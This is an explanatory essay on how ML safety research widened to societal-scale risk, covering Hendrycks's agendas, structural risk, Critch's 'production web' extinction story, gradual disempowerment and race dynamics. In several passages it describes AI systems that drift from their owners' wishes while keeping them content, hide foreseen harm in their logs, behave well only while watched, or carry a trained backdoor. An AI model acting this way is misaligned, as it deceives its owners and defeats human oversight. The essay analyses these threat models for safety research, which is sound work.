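# Why machine learning safety was widened to societal-scale risk, and how the widening was received

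## What was widened, and in which steps

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. ML safety is research on making these systems safe, with emphasis on severe and long-term risks. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, is one part of ML safety, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. A well-aligned model can still do great damage if an attacker takes over the software around it, or if the people who chose its goals chose badly. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers might not properly implement a solution to alignment even if they had one, because the advantage of moving first pushes them to rush deployment.

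Between 2016 and 2024, a series of texts widened ML safety beyond the model to include other software, organisations, markets, ethics and government. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote most of them with co-authors. The widening happened in steps that differ in kind as well as in size.

### From accidents to the surroundings of a model

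*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. Its five research problems all concern how a system is made: the system may cause side effects, exploit loopholes in its reward, have an objective that is impractical to check often, explore dangerously while learning, or meet conditions that differ from its training.

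*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to ground speculative worries in real machine learning research. The next agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), kept that aim but broadened the scope. It defined ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks (rare events that do outsized damage). This definition has a very broad purpose but includes only ML research as a means of achieving it.

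They divided the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding extreme events and deliberate attacks. One example they give is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Monitoring means spotting hazards and misuse, checking whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and searching for hidden functions, such as a face-recognition gate that a saboteur has trained to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Their alignment area is broader than the definition above and includes getting models to represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify. Before the technical problems, they also raised a social one, which is that the goals of powerful systems may come from companies that do not solely pursue the public interest.

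The fourth area, External Safety, was new. Its premise is that ML systems "do not exist in a vacuum". For example, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that attackers can seize an ML system through a flaw in the ordinary software it runs on, so researchers should build ML tools that detect intruders and find and patch insecure code. They also warned that leaders can misuse a system that works perfectly. Nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, they argued, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls during the Cold War. To help leaders avoid such mistakes, they proposed forecasting software and advisory software that points out considerations a leader has missed.

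Comparing their 2021 agenda with the 2016 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that they had broadened the scope to risks in the "deployment context" of ML. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an outside text, also describes their scope as wider than that of the 2016 list because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. According to the 2021 paper, however, a 2015 research agenda by Stuart Russell and others had already included machine ethics and the economic impact of AI, so the scope widened relative to 2016 but not relative to all earlier work.

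Policy, privacy, fairness and ethics got different treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues declared strong support for research on all four and then left them out for reasons of scope. They called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, and they conceded that techno-solutionism has its limits, but they kept to empirical ML research because they expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers. (One oddity is that fairness as a research field stayed outside while fairness as a value stayed in: it appears among the values that models should learn.)

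The paper's introduction also pairs broad causes with a narrow remedy. It names three sources of hazard: starting safety research too late, the unfamiliar complexity of ML systems, and competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues respond even to competitive pressure with more research rather than a proposal about markets or law. They argue that if a strong safety community produces ready-made solutions, safe systems will cost less to build, companies will feel less pressure to take shortcuts, and regulators will be able to set higher standards that intrude less. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that companies skip safety largely because of what it costs. The case they cite, the Boeing 737 MAX, is an example of competitive pressure but not of research relieving it.

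There is decent evidence that the choice of readers set these limits. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors were writing for the whole ML research community and that he wanted more than a third of it to work on safety. To avoid alienating those readers, they had kept existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) implicit. He also described External Safety as technical research for reducing governance risks. That description fits the area well, because it proposes software as a remedy for dangers that lie in how institutions behave. When Hendrycks (2021) previewed the paper for a general audience in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, he covered robustness, monitoring and alignment but left out External Safety. He had promised only a subset of the paper, so the omission matters little.

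In a later version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues renamed the fourth area Systemic Safety but still described it as "reducing deployment hazards". By the 2022 version of *Unsolved problems in ML safety*, they described it as reducing systemic hazards. They had also changed the description of alignment from "steering ML systems" to reducing inherent model hazards.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and sorts hazards by where the danger starts. An inherent hazard belongs to the system itself, like the hazardous materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the broader sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

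The research topics changed much less than the labels. In June 2022, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) listed only technical research under systemic safety. It kept ML for cyberdefence and ML for improving political leaders' judgement, and added cooperative AI, which is work on models that cooperate better with people and with each other.

### Beyond technical research

That list of problems belongs to a series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and the series went further in principle than the list did. It has three pillars:

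- **ML research precedents.** Safety involves technical problems, and the ML community's habits of work (small empirical problems, measured progress) have made it unusually good at solving technical problems.
- **Minimal capabilities externalities.** Safety researchers should avoid making models more capable in general as a by-product of their work.
- **A sociotechnical systems view.** Preventing catastrophes takes more than technical work, and the further work includes better incentives, safety culture and protocols.

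The sociotechnical pillar made non-technical measures part of safety. In 2021 they had counted as worthwhile work for other people to do. Even so, Hendrycks and his co-author Thomas Woodside limited their list to problems suited to empirical ML research, and they rated the systemic problems below the alignment problems. They gave two dots for importance to both cyberdefence and better judgement among leaders, and three to each of the four alignment problems: averseness to power, honesty, moral decision-making and automated moral philosophy.

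They also printed objections to every area, and one of those against cyberdefence challenges the basis of the systemic idea. The objection is that keeping powerful systems out of the wrong hands gains little if they will be about equally safe or unsafe in anybody's hands. Hendrycks and Woodside argued, in contrast, that a system's alignment matters very little if someone can hack the system and misalign it. The disagreement depends on how likely developers are to produce an aligned system in the first place. Security can protect alignment only if an aligned system exists, but it may then determine whether that system stays aligned.

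Hendrycks then made the sociotechnical view the basis of a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which went online in 2024, with a print edition dated 2025. His stated aim is to move "beyond the confines of machine learning", and he draws on engineering, economics, biology, complex systems and philosophy. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), describes AI safety as a societal challenge that cuts across disciplines.

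The book has eight chapters in three parts. The first part, AI and Societal-Scale Risks, has an overview of catastrophic risks and a chapter on how current AI works. A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, whatever its cause. The second part, Safety, has chapters on single AI systems, safety engineering (including safety culture) and complex systems. The third, Ethics and Society, has chapters on machine ethics, collective action problems (including game theory) and governance. The chapter on single systems, which covers most of the 2021 agenda's subject matter, takes up about 60 of nearly 500 pages, while Ethics and Society takes up more than 200. The overview lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Hendrycks matches only rogue AIs to the chapter on single systems.

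The meaning of systemic safety also widened. In the 2021 paper it covered AI for cyberdefence, such as intrusion detectors. The 2024 textbook gives it barely two pages, which begin with cyberdefence and add AI for detecting epidemics and checking false claims. Hendrycks then says that systemic safety also requires physical investment, such as better ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light and stockpiles of masks. A chapter later he counts reducing inequality and improving mental health as systemic safety too, because fewer people might then want to use AI to cause harm. These physical and social measures go well beyond what an ML researcher can deliver.

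### Reducing risk instead of solving alignment

In section 4.1.3 of the textbook, Hendrycks advises people who work on AI safety to talk of making AI safer or reducing risk rather than "solving the alignment problem". He compares this to the way people talk of improving capabilities, not of solving the intelligence problem. Zero risk is probably unattainable, he writes, and searching for an airtight solution could distract from practical measures that would greatly reduce risk. He suggests aiming instead to make catastrophic risks negligible, for instance by keeping the chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century.

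The advice is about more than diction, because of the formula that comes with it. The classic definition multiplies the probability of a harmful event by its severity and adds up the results over all hazards. Hendrycks extends it with two further factors:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h), summed over hazardous events h.

Probability and severity describe the hazard itself. Exposure is how much people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts them when they do. People may not be able to change how deadly a virus is, but masks reduce exposure and vaccines reduce vulnerability. For AI, Hendrycks assigns robustness research to vulnerability, monitoring to exposure, and control of the model to the hazard, with systemic safety acting on the environment around all of these. When the goal is to reduce the sum of the products of these factors,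 measures that don't change the model can count as safety work just as much as those that do.

He warns that the formula is not mathematically rigorous and only shows whether each factor raises or lowers risk. It also doesn't determine where effort should go. If one hazard contributes 10 units of risk and another contributes 1, cutting the larger by a tenth removes one unit, twice as much as halving the smaller. Someone who believes that misaligned systems account for nearly all of the risk can therefore accept all of section 4.1.3 and still work only on alignment. The reframing does rule out the idea that anything short of a complete solution is worthless.

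*Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk, gives technical researchers the same advice, which is to pursue several avenues and stop looking for a "monolithic solution". The language of risk management has since spread, but the practice is still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose systems, and that the new safety practices for such systems often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it.

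Hendrycks's textbook concentrates on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible risks from advanced systems. It leaves many present harms, including harmful malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage, to other books, which he says already cover them well. Although its title includes "ethics" and "society", the textbook therefore leaves out much of AI ethics, the research field concerned with fairness, accountability, rights and power in the use of AI.

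### Causes, harms and remedies

The word "widening" covers three changes that none of these texts separates by name. Widening the causes means including those outside the model, such as a careless organisation or a race between firms. Widening the harms means including unfair treatment or loss of privacy, for example, alongside catastrophe. Widening the remedies means counting non-technical measures, such as laws and audits, as safety work. Each change needs its own argument. If investigators trace an accident to a rushed schedule, they have reason to count schedules among the causes, but they have not yet learned whether the remedy is a law or a better testing tool, or whether privacy belongs to safety.

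Some people accept one of the three while rejecting another. The speaker in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on why safety is "not purely a technical problem", accepts wider causes, arguing that safety is expensive and a common good, so nobody has a proper incentive to invest enough in it. But the speaker keeps the harm narrow, considering only human extinction.

Someone can also accept a wider range of harms while still placing both the cause and the remedy inside the system. An engineer at a bank, for example, may count unfair loan decisions as a safety failure, find the fault in the training data and retrain the model.

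A campaigner who thinks that a misaligned model is the only serious danger might still want a law against training larger models until researchers understand alignment better. That law would be a non-technical remedy for a danger whose cause lies entirely in the model.

A narrow choice of remedies can also reflect a division of labour. The Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic addressed researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk and asked what technical research they could do today. That question fits its audience and implies no view about whether laws would help.

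| Text | Year | Causes outside the model | More kinds of harm | Non-technical remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | no | no | no |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2021 | yes | hardly | endorsed, but left outside |
| *Pragmatic AI Safety* | 2022 | yes | no | yes, in principle |
| Hendrycks, textbook | 2024 | yes | in part | yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The first row is the easiest to judge because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed sorting problems by where in the technical design process things went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of those problems with a real case each to examine what such frameworks fail to address.

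The 2021 paper covers malicious use, which the 2016 definition of an accident excluded. The entry under harms for 2021 is still "hardly" because malicious use is a new cause of familiar kinds of damage, such as that done by a weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. The paper does mention inequality and lost wellbeing in its chapter on alignment, as reasons to distrust the goals that companies would set.

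The textbook's "in part" entry is the most debatable. The chapter on machine ethics has sections on fairness, inequality and wellbeing, and treats them mostly as questions about what a beneficial AI should aim at. The introduction leaves misinformation to other authors, but the book later discusses it as something that defensive AI tools could reduce. Privacy and environmental damage have no sections of their own. Critics can therefore quote the book accurately to argue either that it mixes safety with ethics or that it neglects the people AI harms today.

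## Structural risk: harm without a faulty model or a bad actor

Some harms occur even though every system works as intended and nobody intends harm. If AI can cause such harms, work on the model alone will not prevent them, which is the most basic reason for considering causes outside the model. This danger is usually called structural risk, meaning risk that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea to the discussion of AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*.

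At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video for political ends. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both labels useful but too narrow, because each covers only the last step in a chain of causes. An analyst who looks for a culprit will propose punishments and ethical guidelines, while one who looks for a malfunction will propose better engineering. Both will miss earlier causes, such as the pressure on the engineer.

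One illustration of structural risk involves no AI. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, even though the trains ran properly and nobody misused them. On this view, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise completely or not at all, in a crisis that many historians attribute to defensive decisions and uncertainty. The example shows how a technology could cause harm in this way, but it is weaker evidence that one did, because historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

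Zwetsloot and Dafoe's AI example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. They want analysts to look for cases where technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, as railways did for governments, and for cases where the situation changes how people set up the technology, as happened at Uber.

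They also suggest that a risk is structural to the extent that changing one actor's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They write that, for an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The Uber crash meets this test only in part. More cautious engineers would have left the brake enabled and the victim might have lived, but similar pressures would still have weighed on other teams and firms. The test therefore works better for a level of risk than for a single event.

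### How sensible choices produce a result nobody chose

In an invented example of this mechanism, two firms each hold half of a market worth 100 a year, and each firm's board reviews its AI system's decisions every week. The owners of each firm value the safety from these reviews at 20. While both boards keep the reviews, each firm is worth 50 + 20 = 70 to its owners.

1. The first board notices that its firm would act faster without reviews and could take three quarters of the market. It would gain 75 and lose the safety, and 75 is better than 70, so it drops the reviews.
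2. This changes the second board's position. Keeping the reviews used to cost it nothing in sales. Now it costs half of the firm's sales and leaves the owners with 25 + 20 = 45. Dropping them would restore an even split, worth 50, so the second board drops them too.
3. Both firms are now worth 50 to their owners, where both used to be worth 70. Neither board miscalculated and neither AI system disobeyed. Both boards would have welcomed a binding agreement to keep the reviews.

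The outcome depends on how big an advantage the risky choice gives. If the owners valued the reviews at 30, the first board would compare 75 with 80 and make no change. So a competitive market doesn't always produce structural risk, and much of the later argument is about the size of the advantage.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's gravest example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI that processes surveillance data better might let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them first. A state that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive, and any resulting war need not involve AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They add that a government can change incentives within its own country through regulation and liability, but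 no authority above states can do the same for them. States have sometimes managed to change their incentives themselves, for example with the Montreal Protocol.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch extended this line of thought to human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His main story starts with a product that does what its buyers want. Several technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, including resolving conflicts among staff. Firms that decline to use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

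The most automated firms close deals fastest, and they trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities link up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming a "production web" that can run without outside input. One of them develops an engineering assistant that also upgrades the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, with very generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Meanwhile, the firms sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare.

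Even the firms' boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' activity is bad for them, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms keep producing and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

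Critch tells the story four times with different details. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate too and governments demand fuller reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. The fourth version runs much faster, with automated trading organisations built on a new digital currency. His point is that all four end the same way. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever actors carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process on course by eliminating slower ways of producing things, including production by humans.

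Critch concludes that people could make sure every agent involved strongly prefers not to push humans aside, or they could reduce the competitive pressure and set up more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. But he wrote all four versions and chose how they would end, so they are not independent evidence that the process is robust.

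### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023) later placed the production web in a general classification, "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (*TASRA*), which sorts harms by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Stuart Russell had earlier offered a model with one human and one machine, representing all humans and all machines. Critch and Russell write that this model is not enough for safety. They borrow their method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers repeatedly divide the possible causes of a failure until every case is covered.

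| Type | What puts a harm there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for the technology | The production web |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | A firm accidentally leaks hate speech that it generated to test a filter |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant gets more approval by making its users anxious |
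| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators foresaw the harm and allowed it as a side effect | A firm keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Creators outside the state intend harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponisation | Creators acting for a state intend harm | War |

Critch and Russell's first type matches structural risk. They place the Flash Crash of 2010 there because trading programs from many companies interacted and no single company was responsible for the result. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same event in 2021 to illustrate robustness. Both readings fit, but treating the crash as a robustness failure leads to hardening each program, while treating it as a case of diffused responsibility leads to asking who is watching the market as a whole.

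Critch and Russell's remedies for the first type follow the second reading. They want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and an institution to oversee the worldwide behaviour of algorithms and check whether people can still shut it down or redirect it. They also call for a new technical discipline that would combine control theory and operations research with economics, law and political theory to describe the social setting in which algorithms run.

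*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that a separate category of structural risk would have vague boundaries. Critch's "flash war" story is a borderline case. Two countries each set up a system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force, one system malfunctions, and everyone dies. The malfunction is an accident, but it is fatal only because both countries had chosen to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

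The label also affects who gets blamed. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, he pointed out, and still blame Boeing. A firm that cut corners under competitive pressure would probably prefer its failure to be called structural, which is a reason to use the word for a contributing cause and keep asking who made which decision.

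### Would well-aligned assistants warn their owners?

The production web is meant to show that humanity could die out even if AI systems do what their owners ask, but several alignment researchers doubted that it does. Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management assistants in the story are not aligned with their users. Paul Christiano agreed. He asked Critch why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading, since the outcome would be a catastrophe by its own standards and it should want human help in avoiding it. He also asked why aligned machines would not work as hard to secure food and oxygen, if these were running short, as they did to build factories, and how shareholders could end up with nothing when every machine is meant to benefit them. The story describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive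 business practices, which to Christiano sounded like a direct statement that the firms were misaligned.

Critch answered by explaining how the board loses touch. At first the board and its automated chief executive meet regularly, which keeps the system close to what the board wants but slows the company down. The board therefore tells the system to act without the meetings. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. In this version the board is warned, but as in the example of the two firms, it can't act on the warning alone without falling behind its rivals.

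Christiano disagreed. He thought a system was a central example of misalignment if it kept its owner content from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wanted. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano was asking whether a system meets a threshold. One participant suggested that how misaligned the system is depends on how much work the meetings take. It would be only slightly misaligned if a small team could do them in a couple of days, but badly misaligned from the start if they took a large fraction as much effort as training it.

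The more substantial disagreement was about how much advantage firms gain by caring only about acquiring resources. Critch expected such firms to outcompete those that also care about people, while Christiano thought they would win very slowly. Christiano estimated that if others save 99% of their income and he saves 95%, his share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is nearer to a third, which helps his case. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early in the transition, and that small advantages add up before regulators react. Christiano asked for a concrete example of production-minded parts of rival societies cooperating better than the societies themselves. Critch suggested that automated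 companies might offer each other better prices, which is weak support for a claim on which his whole story depends.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that good alignment between each system and its user would basically block Critch's scenarios. He noted that the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. In his view, leaders with honest advisory systems would learn that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and there are few enough leading powers to make a bargain feasible. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he thought this unlikely. Critch put at least a 10% chance on competing cultures gradually giving up control until humans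 die out this century, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

Another participant proposed a flash war in which the advisers are honest but incompetent. They recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, leaders trust their advice because they do well in other areas, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that systems trusted with such decisions should be able to forecast the danger. This isn't a clean case of harm without a fault either, because the systems give bad advice even though they aren't misaligned.

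Shah then observed that the production web depends on failures of both coordination and alignment, and that the story would not be very plausible if people fixed either. Critch agreed. This greatly weakens the story as proof that structural risk exists apart from alignment, but the story still supports the more modest claim that competition can lead people to accept systems they know to be imperfectly aligned. The nuclear example is a better candidate for harm without a faulty model, because an adviser might truthfully tell a frightened government that waiting is dangerous.

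Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) leaves structural risks out of scope, on the grounds that no single technical solution is likely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the range of a capable human.) This reason is about the limits of technical research and doesn't imply that the risk is small. The paper adds that better alignment would help people carry out solutions to structural problems. This is close to Shulman's point about honest advisers, though an adviser mainly helps the people it advises.

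### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems could serve a firm or a government well while ordinary people lose influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about existential risk on this possibility. The paper uses "alignment" more broadly than usual, to mean the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want.

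In this sense, they argue, economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people today, for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to work. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI takes over this work, both influences weaken.

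The argument is most detailed for the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their labour, and people spend the money, which leads firms to make what people want. If AI replaces the workers, they lose their wages, and household spending falls unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Strikes and boycotts, which people use to pressure firms deliberately, would also weaken, because employers could run on AI labour and boycotters would have little spending to withhold.

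Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, and someone still has to know when and why to apply it. AI may compete for that work as well. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would speed up the change:

- Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose out to firms that hand over decisions.
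- A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.
- Human labour comes with taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, and AI labour has few equivalents.
- People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary when it comes.

Citizens could lose influence over the state mainly because it no longer needs their taxes. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and listen to them, but one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that they are represented. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to act on the results. In culture, AI would displace people from artistic creation and even from companionship, and it could give states unprecedented influence over what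 people believe and do. People might then find it harder to organise to protect their other means of influence.

These changes can reinforce each other. Voters might try to use the state to protect wages, for example, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two economic outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through a basic income, but lose their say over where resources go. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

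In such a world, aligning an AI system with an institution may not protect people, because the system will pursue whatever the institution wants. Suppose a finance ministry asks its AI system to secure revenue, and nearly all revenue comes from AI companies, so the ministry no longer needs healthy and educated taxpayers. A system that follows its instructions perfectly will look after those companies. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

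This avoids part of Christiano's objection. He asked why shareholders would lose out to systems that serve them, and here the shareholders may do very well while everybody else loses influence. The claim that all of humanity would lose influence is harder to defend, because someone would still own the machines and could tell them what to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee, and that some AI systems may even effectively own themselves. But Christiano's question then applies again, since a well-aligned system ought to help its owner understand what it is doing.

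### Whether people would push back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the argument on sociological grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues together with a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of rights build up until society collapses. He credits both with bringing society into the analysis of existential risk, but argues that they remain technologically deterministic, treating technology as the driving force and society as what it acts on.

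His most specific criticism is that both scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that would slow them down. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance are common in history. People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could set off political upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A reader of Critch's story had made a related objection, that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

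The criticism is fair if the scenarios are read as forecasts, but it exaggerates how much they neglect resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer "not necessarily", because pressure in one system undermines the defences in another. They answer the appeal to history by arguing that past regimes and economies, even the worst, relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Past resistance therefore succeeded in a world where the resisters' labour mattered.

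Which side is right may depend on timing. People have most of their traditional leverage if they resist while firms and governments still need them, but may have little if they wait until automation is nearly complete. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect early resistance, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed. Conflict could also make things worse, and he expects that trajectories might branch, reverse or shift abruptly. His argument should lower confidence in a smooth slide into disempowerment, though it is less clear that it should lower estimates of the overall danger.

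Modelling has not settled the matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart: AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose economically viable jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. The flowchart helps identify where to intervene, and it places much of the intervention late in the chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. But it gives no measured probabilities that one step will lead to the next. Jedlička also discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama (2025) in which AI improves itself until it passes a technological threshold. They assume that limited resources are the only outside disruption to the process, so the model cannot test whether society would interrupt it.

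The statistics that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour and consumption provide a baseline for testing their argument. Labour's share has been stable for a century, which is evidence that earlier technology did not remove the economy's dependence on people. Their argument predicts a long fall in that share and a shift of tax revenue from wages to AI profits. Seeing those changes would not be enough to confirm the argument, because it also predicts that people will lose influence as a result. Researchers would have to measure that separately, for example by checking whether governments become less responsive to voters as they depend less on voters' taxes.

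### Telling a structural failure from an alignment failure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest changing one actor and seeing whether the risk remains, but this test cannot distinguish structural failures from alignment failures. If a thousand firms used copies of the same misaligned model, correcting one copy would barely change the risk, so the test would classify it as structural even though the cause is a flaw in the model. A better test is to imagine correcting every system at once, so that each does what its owner would want if fully informed, while leaving the competition between owners unchanged. If the harm disappears, it was an alignment failure; otherwise, the cause is the owners' situation or what they want.

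Nobody can run that experiment on a whole economy, but investigators could look for evidence in records, especially of what a system predicted and what it reported to its owner. If its logs show that it predicted the harm and hid it, or that it behaved well only while someone was checking, the failure is in alignment. If it gave a clear warning, and board minutes show that the directors understood it and went ahead because their rivals would not stop, the failure is structural. Investigators could then check whether a binding agreement among the firms reduced the harm without any change to the models.

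Logs that record nothing about the harm are harder to interpret. The system may have been too weak to foresee the harm, which would suggest a lack of competence. Or it may have had nothing to report because its owner was getting exactly what the owner wanted, as in the finance ministry example. In that case, investigators would have to compare the people the system served with the people it harmed. If these are different people, even perfect obedience is little evidence that the system was safe for the rest of society.

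## Competition that lowers spending on safety

A company can know how to make its product safer and still choose not to. Uber's engineers, for example, switched off an emergency brake in their self-driving car. AI developers may face a similar choice over testing, monitoring and security, which take time that a competitor can use to win customers. If so, researchers could invent a good safety method that hardly anyone uses.

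Hendrycks's textbook gives the first chatbots as an example. Some companies held theirs back because they worried about harmful misinformation. Others released first and won attention and investment, and the cautious companies then rushed out their own. Hendrycks names no company here and doesn't say which precautions anyone skipped, so the example illustrates the claim more than it supports it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the claim more exact.

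### When releasing early is the better choice

Suppose two laboratories have each finished a model, and an existing three-month test would catch most of either model's dangerous faults. Each laboratory can delay its release to run the test or release immediately. The table gives invented values for each outcome, first for laboratory A and then for laboratory B.

| | B delays | B releases at once |
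|---|---|---|
| A delays | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A releases at once | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

In the textbook's notation, *a* is the payoff when both sides hold back, *b* for holding back alone, *c* for breaking away alone, and *d* when neither holds back. If *c* > *a* and *d* > *b*, breaking away is the better choice whatever the other side does, which game theorists call a dominant choice. Here 7 > 6 and 4 > 1, so both laboratories release immediately and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which also requires that *a* > *d*, since otherwise neither side would have lost anything by racing.

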